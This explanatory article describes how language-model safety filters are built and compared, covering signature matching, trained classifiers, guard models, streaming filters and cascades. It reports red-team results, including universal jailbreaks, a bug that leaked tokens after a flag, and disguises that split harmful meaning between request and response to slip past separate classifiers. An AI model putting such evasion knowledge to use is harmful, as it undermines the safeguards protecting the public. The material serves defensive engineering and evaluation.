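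The main weakness of matching is delay, because the filter lets new material through until somebody has noticed it, confirmed that it is harmful, written the signature and distributed it. GitHub refreshes its index of public code every few months, so a program published last week may not be in it. Microsoft's documentation for a similar detector in its Azure cloud service long carried a warning that the index only went up to April 2023. Training a classifier on a few examples of a new attack can shorten the delay, but somebody still has to find the first example.

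Faster updates do not help much against rewording, because a person can reword a request faster than an analyst can describe the old version. dogesec concludes that exact matching of prompts "will always trail attacker iteration". The strict methods work best on files, pictures, keys and published text, where a changed copy is usually less useful to the person who wants it.

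## Classifiers trained to judge a response

A classifier can catch reworded requests that a signature would miss, but it takes more work to build. Developers write a policy, gather examples, label them, train the model and set a threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these steps for a pair of filters that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The models used in the paper are long out of date, but few providers have explained their filters so fully. Anthropic also followed much the same steps when it revised its biology classifier in 2026.

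### Writing the policy and making examples

Anthropic calls the policy a constitution. It lists in plain English which kinds of content are restricted and which are permitted. In the example for chemical weapons, restricted content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for avoiding needless refusals. A classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry can easily learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

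Real examples of weapons requests are rare and take a long time to collect, so the researchers generated most of their training data:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which its developers have not trained to refuse, writes requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless responses to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and otherwise transform the examples without changing their meaning.
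4. A model writes new jailbreak attempts from descriptions of known ones.
5. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text.

Labeling takes almost no extra work, because the developers know which category each example was meant to illustrate. But a model asked for a dangerous response may write a vague and useless one, which then carries the wrong label. IBM relied more on people for its Granite Guardian models. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the company hired people from diverse backgrounds to label unwanted content, and added synthetic data from exercises in which its own staff attacked older models.

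*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes an early version of Anthropic's training set that contained about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Real traffic contains far less harm, so the same score corresponds to a lower probability of harm. Suppose a classifier trained on an even mixture gives a request a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is harmful. If only one real request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds shrink by a factor of about 10,000, and the true probability is about 0.09%. Developers therefore have to choose a threshold based on how the classifier scores ordinary traffic, not on the training data.

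### Training and setting the threshold

Anthropic trained two classifiers, each a language model adapted to the task. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads the response without the request. During training, the program compares each score *p* with the label and computes a penalty, called cross-entropy:

penalty = −ln *p* for a harmful example, and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one

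A harmful example that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, and one that scores 0.01 gets a penalty of 4.6. The program adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, so confident mistakes have the most influence. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop a response partway.

Either classifier can block an exchange, so the researchers chose the two thresholds together, testing many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most test jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Cunningham and colleagues note that false positives should be much more common on OR-Bench than in ordinary use, because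 the set contains so many borderline cases.

### The red-team test

Red-teaming means hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version of the filters, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got answers to all ten. A language model graded the answers by how much relevant detail they contained.

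None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five. One apparent success came from a software error that testing the classifier alone would not have revealed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response.

The filters in this test also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. The researchers built another version, aimed at chemical weapons, with a longer permitted list, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The guarded model needed 23.7% more compute to run. In automated tests, the guarded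 system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds that weren't in the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone.

The red-team result and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Anthropic got better evidence on a newer version in February 2025, when it opened that version to the public for a week. The filters were hard to beat, but four participants got past all eight challenges, one of them with a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with classifiers that judge the request and response together.

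### Guard models with a fixed list of harms

Few businesses can train classifiers on this scale, and many use a ready-made guard model instead. In December 2023, Meta released the first Llama Guard, a small Llama 2 model trained on about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. The model reads a numbered list of harm categories followed by the conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and the number of any category that applies. A program can use the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score and compare it with a threshold.

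The first version of Llama Guard had six categories. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, has more than twice as many, and Llama Guard 4, from 2025, also accepts images. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes both, alongside newer guard models from Alibaba and NVIDIA with built-in category lists. One of NVIDIA's lists has 23 categories, including profanity and "Immoral/Unethical".

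Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* how Cloudflare runs Llama Guard 3 on its customers' incoming prompts. Customers can log prompts in some of the model's 13 default categories and block those in others. The system allows two seconds for each analysis, then proceeds without any unfinished checks, which limits the delay for users. They also warn that categories such as defamation and elections depend on current events, and the model does not know about events after its training.

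A classifier's fixed list of categories is convenient when it matches what the operator wants to block. The operator can turn a category on or off with immediate effect. The operator can also add a description of a new category to the list the model reads, but the model may apply it unreliably because it wasn't trained on examples of that category. Making the new category reliable generally requires labelling examples and retraining the model.

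### Guard models that read the policy

Many rules are too specific for any general list. For example, a bank may want its chatbot to discuss only finance. Eisele (2026) argues in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* that fixed "safe" and "unsafe" labels cannot adapt to a business's context.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two guard models that read a policy written by the operator along with the text to be judged, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. OpenAI has since published policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. These policies are written as prompts, so developers can use them directly or adapt them.

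Changing a rule requires only editing the policy, so an operator can respond to a new kind of harm the same day. But checking is slow and takes a lot of computing power, because the model reads the whole policy and reasons about it for every item. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that this makes it hard to check all of a platform's content. For Safety Reasoner, a similar internal model, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what to check, and sometimes lets the conversation continue during the check. Even so, the company has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning in some launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

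### General language models as judges

An operator can also give the policy to a general language model and ask for a verdict, without any special training. OpenAI's tests show how much the special training adds. The safeguard models are retrained versions of its general gpt-oss models, so the two can be compared directly:

| Model | Every policy judged correctly | OpenAI's 2022 test set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
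|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking (general model) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

F1 combines precision and detection rate in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

For instance, the invented detector with 45% precision and a 90% detection rate has an F1 of 60%. The scores in the first column look low because OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 47%.

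The safeguard training helped most on this harder task, raising the score by nearly 14 points, compared with fewer than three on each of the other two tests. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did better than gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's 2022 set but worse on ToxicChat. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the safeguard models.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when they tested a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples. Their trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of these three setups, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. Anthropic was testing its own method, and general models have improved greatly since, so the gap in accuracy may be smaller now. The difference in cost is more likely to persist, because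 a small model trained for one job needs less computing than a large general-purpose one.

The main attraction of a judge is that it needs no training data, which suits a team that has just written its first policy. Changing the policy affects each design differently:

| Design | Where the rules are | What a new rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for one policy | In the training examples | New examples and retraining |
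| Guard model with a fixed list | In the training examples and the list of categories | Retraining, unless an existing category covers it |
| Guard model that reads a policy | In the policy text | Editing the text |
| General model as judge | In the instructions | Editing the instructions |

With any of these, the operator also has to update the labels on its test examples and recheck the threshold. Editing a sentence of policy takes a minute, but checking whether the model applies it correctly takes much longer. An operator that rents a general model should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model.

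### Comparing accuracy, delay and cost

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe attracted a lot of interest with Jev, a "decision model". Like a judge, Jev accepts criteria in ordinary language, but it returns probabilities instead of text. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) puts its price at $0.042 per million input tokens and its delay at roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds. TypeSafe published no test scores, so others began to measure Jev's performance.

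*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares guardrails sold by the software company Red Hat with Jev on safety performance, cost and delay. A month earlier, Red Hat (2026) introduced two guardrail benchmarks built from public datasets, one for jailbreaks and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and one for toxic and profane language.

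Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) covers a wider field, with 21 systems and 534 decisions. These are general decisions and not a safety test, so the results are a better guide to cost than to how well a model would catch misuse. Four of the systems scored as follows, with the first three measures out of 100:

| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
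| Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | 83 | 83 | $0.040 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low effort) | 97 | 90 | 78 | $0.242 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 68 | 82 | $0.264 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | $0.594 |

Calibration measures how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Jev came first overall because the ranking gives cost the same weight as each of the other measures. If the ranking left out cost, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek would both overtake Jev. A service that checks 100 million exchanges a day would pay about $4,000 a day for Jev and about $24,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Whether the extra accuracy is worth $20,000 a day depends on how much the service loses from a missed case or a false alarm.

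Artificial Analysis ran a comparison specifically on safety, in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models in it. Each model classified 7,232 prompts from three public test sets:

- WildGuardTest contributed 1,699 prompts, some synthetic and some written by people.
- ToxicChat contributed 5,083 real prompts from users of a public chatbot, of which about 7% are toxic.
- XSTest contributed 450 handwritten prompts. Of these, 250 are safe but use words that often appear in dangerous requests, and the rest are unsafe.

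Artificial Analysis averaged the three F1 scores and measured delay on 450 of the prompts. It concluded that no guard model is best for every purpose, since some catch more unsafe prompts but also block more safe ones. The comparison did not include responses, so it doesn't show which guard is best at detecting harmful answers to innocent-looking questions. It also doesn't show how a guard would perform on a busy service, because it measured delay one request at a time.

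A comparison can also mislead if it uses a poorly chosen threshold. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, describes a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10. It separates the two perfectly, but at the default threshold of 0.50 it catches no failures. Saha recommends choosing the threshold on one part of a labelled set and measuring performance on another, because a threshold chosen and tested on the same examples will look better than it is. As a demonstration, Saha used decision models to find errors in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent, and some of the models improved considerably with tuning.

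### Why scores do not carry over

People often disagree about which requests are harmful. In *WildGuard* (2024), Han and colleagues had three annotators label each item in WildGuardTest. The annotators' agreement was 0.55 on whether prompts were harmful and 0.50 on whether responses were, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Taking the majority view gives every item a label, but different annotators could easily have reversed some of those labels.

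A few wrong labels can distort a classifier's score when harmful prompts are rare. If 70 of 1,000 prompts are truly harmful and annotators wrongly mark 2% of the harmless ones as harmful, they add about 19 prompts to the harmful group. A perfect classifier would flag only 70 of those 89 prompts, so its measured detection rate would be 79%.

Test sets also apply different rules. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard treats a romance scene between consenting adults as safe, while NVIDIA's list of 23 categories has separate ones for sexual content and profanity. A guard that follows one set of rules will score lower on a test labelled under the other. Artificial Analysis did not rewrite its policy to suit each test set. This made the comparison fairer, but each score partly reflects how closely the policy matched the test set's rules.

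F1 also depends on the share of harmful items in a test set, so scores from different test sets are not comparable. A guard with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have an F1 of about 92% on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe. With the same two rates, its F1 would be about 70% on ToxicChat, where about 7% are toxic.

Another problem with public test sets is that their prompts, or close copies, can end up in a guard's training data. Some guards that do very well on familiar prompts do far worse on newly written ones. An operator's most useful test is a fresh sample of its own traffic, labelled under its own policy, even if it has only a few hundred items.

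### Turning one attack into a thousand examples

Retraining can be slow because somebody has to gather many examples of a new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a language model could supply them. They gave their defences as little as one successful example of each of six published kinds of jailbreak. A model summarised how the example worked and wrote imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each kind of attack. The researchers added harmless conversations, retrained Llama Guard 2 on the mixture, and reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

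Given one example of each kind of attack, the retrained guard cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average. The reduction was 93.6% on variants kept out of the training data to imitate attackers who adapt. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Generating more imitations made a large difference, but using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains.

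Peng and colleagues had a language model write regular expressions from the same imitations, which allows a direct comparison between a classifier and a signature. Regular expressions based on one example of each attack reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kinds more than fifteenfold. They lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained guard did. An operator could reasonably use a regular expression as a stopgap while training and testing the new classifier.

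Constitutional Classifiers applied the same idea before any attack occurred, by adding imitations of known jailbreaks to the original training data. Sharma and colleagues also used the method to fix weaknesses they found during development, without collecting new data by hand. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed retraining on synthetic versions of newly discovered jailbreaks among its standard responses.

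Retraining is quicker this way, but it still depends on finding the first example. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after the response had gone out, which is itself a detection problem. They also fixed their variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new ones against the updated guard. Each update also needs testing on harmless traffic because it can add false alarms. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon researchers' discovery did add them.

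## Filtering a response while it is being written

Developers train most guard models on finished responses, which makes them awkward to use with streaming. Checking only the finished response means either delaying it or flagging a problem after the user has seen the text. An earlier check covers only a partial response, and the most important part may not have been written yet.

### How often to check

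Suppose a response has 300 tokens, in 15 sentences of 20 tokens each. The first 200 tokens are harmless and the last 100 are harmful. For a perfect filter that works instantly, the choice of schedule has these effects:

| When the filter checks | Checks made before it stops the response | Harmful tokens shown if text appears at once | Text the user waits for if the service shows only checked text |
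|---|---|---|---|
| After every token | 201 | 1 | One token |
| After every sentence | 11 | 20 | One sentence |
| At the end | 1 | 100 | The whole response |

Holding text back until the filter has checked it reduces the harmful tokens shown to the user to zero on any schedule, but adds the delay in the last column. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the delay is 0.4 seconds for a sentence and six seconds for the whole response.

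Frequent checks also require a lot of computation, because an ordinary guard model rereads the response from the beginning each time. For a harmless response of 300 tokens, the guard reads 2,400 tokens if it checks after every sentence and 45,150 if it checks after every token. A guard built for streaming keeps its earlier computations and processes each token only once.

### Why unfinished text is hard to label

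Two responses to a question about ransomware might both begin by explaining that it is malware that encrypts a victim's files and keeps them locked until the victim pays. One then recommends backups, and the other supplies working ransomware code.

Training data usually has one label for each whole response. The simplest way to make examples for a streaming filter is to cut each response into partial texts and give every piece the label of the whole. The shared opening then appears once as harmless and once as harmful. Under cross-entropy training, the score with the lowest total penalty is the share of harmful labels, here 50%, although the sentence could come from an encyclopedia. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, point out that with this method even "I" or "The" counts as unsafe whenever it begins an unsafe response. They add that Anthropic's Constitutional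 Classifiers learned from copied labels of this kind. (Anthropic's later probes limit the damage by smoothing their scores and weighting the training penalty.)

A developer could instead take a classifier trained on finished responses and run it on unfinished ones, but this can cause many more false alarms. In *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), the largest ordinary classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless responses when it judged each of them once, at the end. It wrongly flagged about 37% when it judged the text after every token, even though the researchers had tuned how many flagged tokens it took to stop a response.

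Some of that increase comes from the number of checks, since a single false alarm can stop a harmless response. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 15 checks would stop 7% of harmless responses and 300 checks would stop 78%. Real errors are correlated because each partial text is nearly the same as the one before, so the true increase is smaller.

Li and colleagues labeled individual words by having a language model pick out the harmful sentences in each response and a program mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. They trained a monitor to judge both the latest token and the whole response, with an extra penalty when the two judgments conflicted. The monitor stops a response once it counts a set number of harmful tokens. Raising that number increased precision from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the detection rate from about 99% to 91%.

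On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a response. But the test responses came from the same collection as the training data, and harmful words were spread fairly evenly through them. A response like the one in the table, which turns harmful two-thirds of the way through, would take longer to catch.

### Finding the first harmful token

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe a more careful way to label partial text. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and their guard comes in one version that reads finished text and another, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that scores every token as it arrives. To train the streaming version, they located the point where each harmful response turned harmful:

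1. They cut the response after each token and had several language models continue it in different ways.
2. The version of the guard that reads finished text judged the results. A cut passed this test if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or "controversial", a label for content that some policies allow and others forbid.
3. Another language model judged the partial text alone, without predicting what might follow. This step was necessary because some models will continue even a harmless text in a harmful way.
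4. The first token to pass both tests became the boundary. Everything before it counted as safe, and everything from there on took the label of the whole response.

With this method the opening about encryption should be safe in both ransomware responses.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row, so that a single wrongly flagged token does not stop a harmless response. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, this rule would reduce the share of harmless 300-token responses that are stopped from 78% to about 0.7%. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the actual benefit is smaller. The rule delays a correct flag by one token.

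Zhao and colleagues found that the streaming version scored about two points lower than the full-text version on F1, which combines precision and detection rate. They also tested its timing on 813 harmful responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. In nearly 86% of cases, the first flag fell within that sentence. But Kavumba and colleagues, who later used the same responses, noted that in 91% of them the marked sentence opens the response. The test is therefore a poor measure of how the guard handles a response that starts harmlessly and turns harmful later.

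### SentGuard

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable judgments, and that checking at the end of each sentence is a better compromise. Their program treats commas as sentence endings, along with full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, so the average piece is only about ten tokens long.

The training data, called StreamSafe, consists of about 9,000 full conversations and 53,000 partial ones. Some come from a public safety dataset. For the others, the researchers generated potentially harmful requests and collected both safe and unsafe responses to them. In each unsafe response, the first sentence containing unsafe material is marked, and its position determines how the program labels the partial conversations.

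If each sentence of the earlier 15-sentence response formed one piece, the program would produce two harmless examples, one containing the first ten sentences and the other a shorter opening, and four harmful examples, containing the first 11, the first 12, the first 13 and all 15 sentences. Most of the examples fall close to the point where the response turns harmful, which is where the model most needs training. A safe response yields two examples, an early portion and the complete text, both labelled harmless.

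Training has two stages. In the first, a small Qwen model learns to judge complete conversations, where all the evidence is available. In the second, it trains on complete and partial texts together, with the penalty for mistakes on partial texts multiplied by four:

total penalty = penalty on complete texts + 4 × penalty on partial texts

On WildGuardTest, the model trained on both complete conversations and partial texts detected 89% of harmful responses within the first two pieces, compared with 61% for a model trained only on complete conversations.

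While the system is running, the checks overlap with the writing:

1. The guarded model writes the first piece of its response into a hidden buffer.
2. While the model writes the second piece, SentGuard checks the first.
3. If SentGuard finds nothing unsafe, the service shows the first piece to the user. SentGuard then checks the first two pieces together while the model writes the third, and so on.
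4. If SentGuard flags the text, the service intervenes, for instance by stopping the model, before the latest piece reaches the user.

Yu and colleagues calculated the delay for an average response of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces that each take 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the model writes the next piece during each check, only the final check adds delay, as long as a piece takes more than 36 milliseconds to write. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token piece takes 62.5 milliseconds, so the added delay is 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the checks begin to fall behind, and the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds. The user also sees no text until the first piece is complete.

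The researchers compared SentGuard with seven other models on five test sets, revealing each response one piece at a time. They counted a false positive if a model flagged a safe response at any point. Averaged over the five sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of harmful responses within two pieces and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. The averages for Qwen3Guard-Stream were about 70% and 9%. SentGuard's false-positive rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. Many of the safe responses in these sets deal with sensitive subjects, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use.

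The detection figure counts pieces from the start of the response, not from the point where the harm begins, so a guard that flags the harmless opening of a response that later turns harmful gets full credit for an early detection. The false-positive rate does not count these mistakes, because it covers only responses that stay safe to the end. On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard flagged 96% of harmful responses after a single piece. Unless nearly all of those responses are harmful from the first few words, some of the flags came before any harmful text.

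### StreamGuard

Kavumba and colleagues treat early suspicion as the goal. StreamGuard, the guard that they developed at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, forecasts how harmful the rest of a response is likely to be. To create the training targets, they cut responses to unsafe requests at many points and had four language models write four continuations from each cut. A guard model scored each completed text between 0 and 1, and the average became the target:

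target = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) ÷ 16

If two of the 16 continuations of the ransomware opening scored 1 and the others scored 0, the target would be 0.125. If the response then promised a working program, perhaps 15 of 16 continuations would be harmful, and the target would rise to 0.94 before any code appeared. Under Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels, that text would still be safe if it contained nothing harmful yet.

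A label copied from the finished response is in effect a forecast based on a single continuation, so averaging over 16 continuations gives a much steadier target. But the target depends on which models write the continuations. When only a Llama model wrote them, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of harmful responses on time, compared with 85.9% when only a Qwen model did.

A guard that forecasts harm will cut off some harmless responses, however well it is trained. StreamGuard's default threshold is 0.5, so it stops a response with a forecast of 0.6. Even if that forecast is perfectly accurate, it could mean that four in ten such responses would have stayed harmless. An operator can raise the threshold, but the guard will then react later.

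StreamGuard follows Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of flagging a response after two unsafe scores in a row. In the timing test, Kavumba and colleagues counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one. The largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% of the 813 responses on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. Since all 813 responses are harmful, the researchers measured false alarms separately, on safe responses from XSTest that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. The two models had nearly the same false-alarm rate, at 4.5% and 4.6%. The medium-sized StreamGuard model had a higher rate than its closest Qwen counterpart, at 6.0% against 4.9%.

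StreamGuard is also fast enough to keep up with the models it checks. Its largest version took 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 9.8 milliseconds per token and a 70-billion-parameter one took 99. If a guard takes *r* milliseconds per decision and the model takes *g* milliseconds per token, about *r*/*g* − 1 extra tokens reach the user before the stop takes effect, or none if *r* is smaller than *g*.

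The researchers also compared accuracy on six sets of responses. The table gives F1 scores for ten of the guards, most of them with 7 to 12 billion parameters:

| Guard | Text it judges | XSTest | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Safe-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Finished | 89.8 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 45.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Finished | 88.9 | 83.3 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 68.9 |
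| WildGuard | Finished | 94.7 | 86.3 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 81.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Finished | 86.3 | 60.4 | 49.9 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 44.2 | 62.3 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | Finished | 83.0 | 62.9 | 52.4 | 67.6 | 74.9 | 52.6 | 65.6 |
| NemoGuard | Finished | 86.2 | 81.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 87.6 | 57.6 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard | Finished | 63.4 | 71.1 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 63.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | Finished | 92.1 | 87.2 | 78.9 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 70.5 | 83.6 |
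| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) | Unfinished | 87.5 | 85.0 | 77.0 | 85.9 | 82.6 | 64.6 | 80.4 |
| StreamGuard | Unfinished | 89.9 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 86.6 | 84.5 | 69.2 | 81.9 |

("Strict" means that controversial content counts as unsafe.)

StreamGuard's average is only 1.7 points below that of the best guard that reads finished text, so a guard can judge a response early without losing much accuracy. StreamGuard's training data contributed to this result, because it included the training portions of BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0 and the training set that accompanies WildGuardTest.

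Scores depend far more on the test set than on whether the text is finished. Llama Guard 3 scores from 45.2 to 89.8 across test sets. Scores can also differ widely under the same test set name. On finished responses from Safe-RLHF, the same Llama Guard model scores 45.2 in this table but 88.7 in Yu and colleagues' paper. The two teams must have used different items or different labels, so scores from the two papers cannot be compared. Neither team tested the other's guard, so it remains unclear whether SentGuard or StreamGuard is better.

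### What providers offer, and text already shown

Cloud providers let customers choose between delaying a response and showing text before it has been checked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. In the default, synchronous mode, Bedrock holds each chunk of a response until the filter has checked it, so the text appears a little later. In the asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends the text while the filter checks it in the background.

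Customers can also set the chunk size for Bedrock's agents. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, the default is one check for every 50 characters, and a larger interval means larger chunks and fewer checks. At roughly four characters per token, the 300-token response would go through 24 checks, somewhat more than one per sentence.

Microsoft offers a similar choice for the OpenAI models on its Azure service. By default, the service holds text back and releases it in chunks after checking them. Customers can instead use an asynchronous filter, which removes the wait, but its warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late, and the response continues until then. That is around 250 tokens, so all 100 harmful tokens in the example could appear before the warning. When Microsoft (2023) introduced this option, it acknowledged that users might see some harmful content. It initially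 limited the option to approved customers, but any customer can now turn it on.

If a filter flags text after it has been displayed, the application can delete the text or cover it with a notice. By then the user may have read or copied it, or a program receiving it may have run any code it contains. Asynchronous filtering is therefore a poor choice for private data, since a home address can be disclosed in ten tokens. It is easier to justify where harm builds up over several paragraphs, as with a long set of instructions, which loses much of its value if it is cut off early.

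A system that holds back some text can also repair a response instead of ending it. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with a system that keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden. When the guard flags something, the system discards the unsafe text and has the model try again, up to five times. In a test made up mostly of harmful requests, this raised the share of responses judged safe by a larger Qwen model from 47.5% to 85.7%. The rewriting added an average delay of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

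## Combining cheap and expensive checks

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a provider that runs a large guard model on every exchange spends most of the money checking exchanges about things like recipes and homework. A cascade saves money by running a cheap check on every exchange and the large model only on those the cheap check flags as suspicious.

### What a cascade costs

Suppose the cheap check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive check costs *c*₂, and the cheap check passes on a share *p* of the traffic. The average cost per exchange is then

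cost = *c*₁ + *p* · *c*₂

In a cascade that Anthropic built for Claude, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If *c*₂ is 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. Running the second stage on everything would take 1, so the cascade saves more than half. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's total, the same share that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) reports.

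By the same formula, halving the share passed on would reduce the overall cost from 0.433 to 0.383, while halving the cost of the first stage would reduce the overall cost to 0.267.

A cascade can miss more harmful exchanges than its second stage would alone, because the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those it receives, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. Designers therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms. These use some computing time but rarely affect users, because the second stage clears nearly all of them. Anthropic chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data.

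### Judging the request and response together

The cascade was one part of a larger redesign. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for responses. A response judged without its request can look harmless because part of its meaning is in the request. "Yes, but leave it overnight first" could be about bread dough or an explosive. Anthropic's testers found that attackers could get past both classifiers by making the harmful meaning hard to see in the request or the response alone.

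Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. Cunningham and colleagues were concerned about the gap between the two disguises, since it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's performance less.

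Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the response in the context of the request. It reads the request first, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it, keeping its earlier computations between batches. Their existing request classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well as an exchange classifier without special training or other changes. But the new arrangement cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, which had used a smaller model to read responses.

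To compare the systems, Anthropic paid people to try to make them answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older pair in 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. One of the two in the exchange classifier worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find.

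The researchers then built the two-stage cascade, with both stages judging whole exchanges. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier, and the computing cost fell by a factor of 5.4. The cascade design does not deserve all the credit for that. The second stage used a newer and more efficient classifier, which would have cut the cost by a factor of three by itself, so the two-stage arrangement contributed a factor of about 1.8. (The formula gives 2.3, but it uses round figures.)

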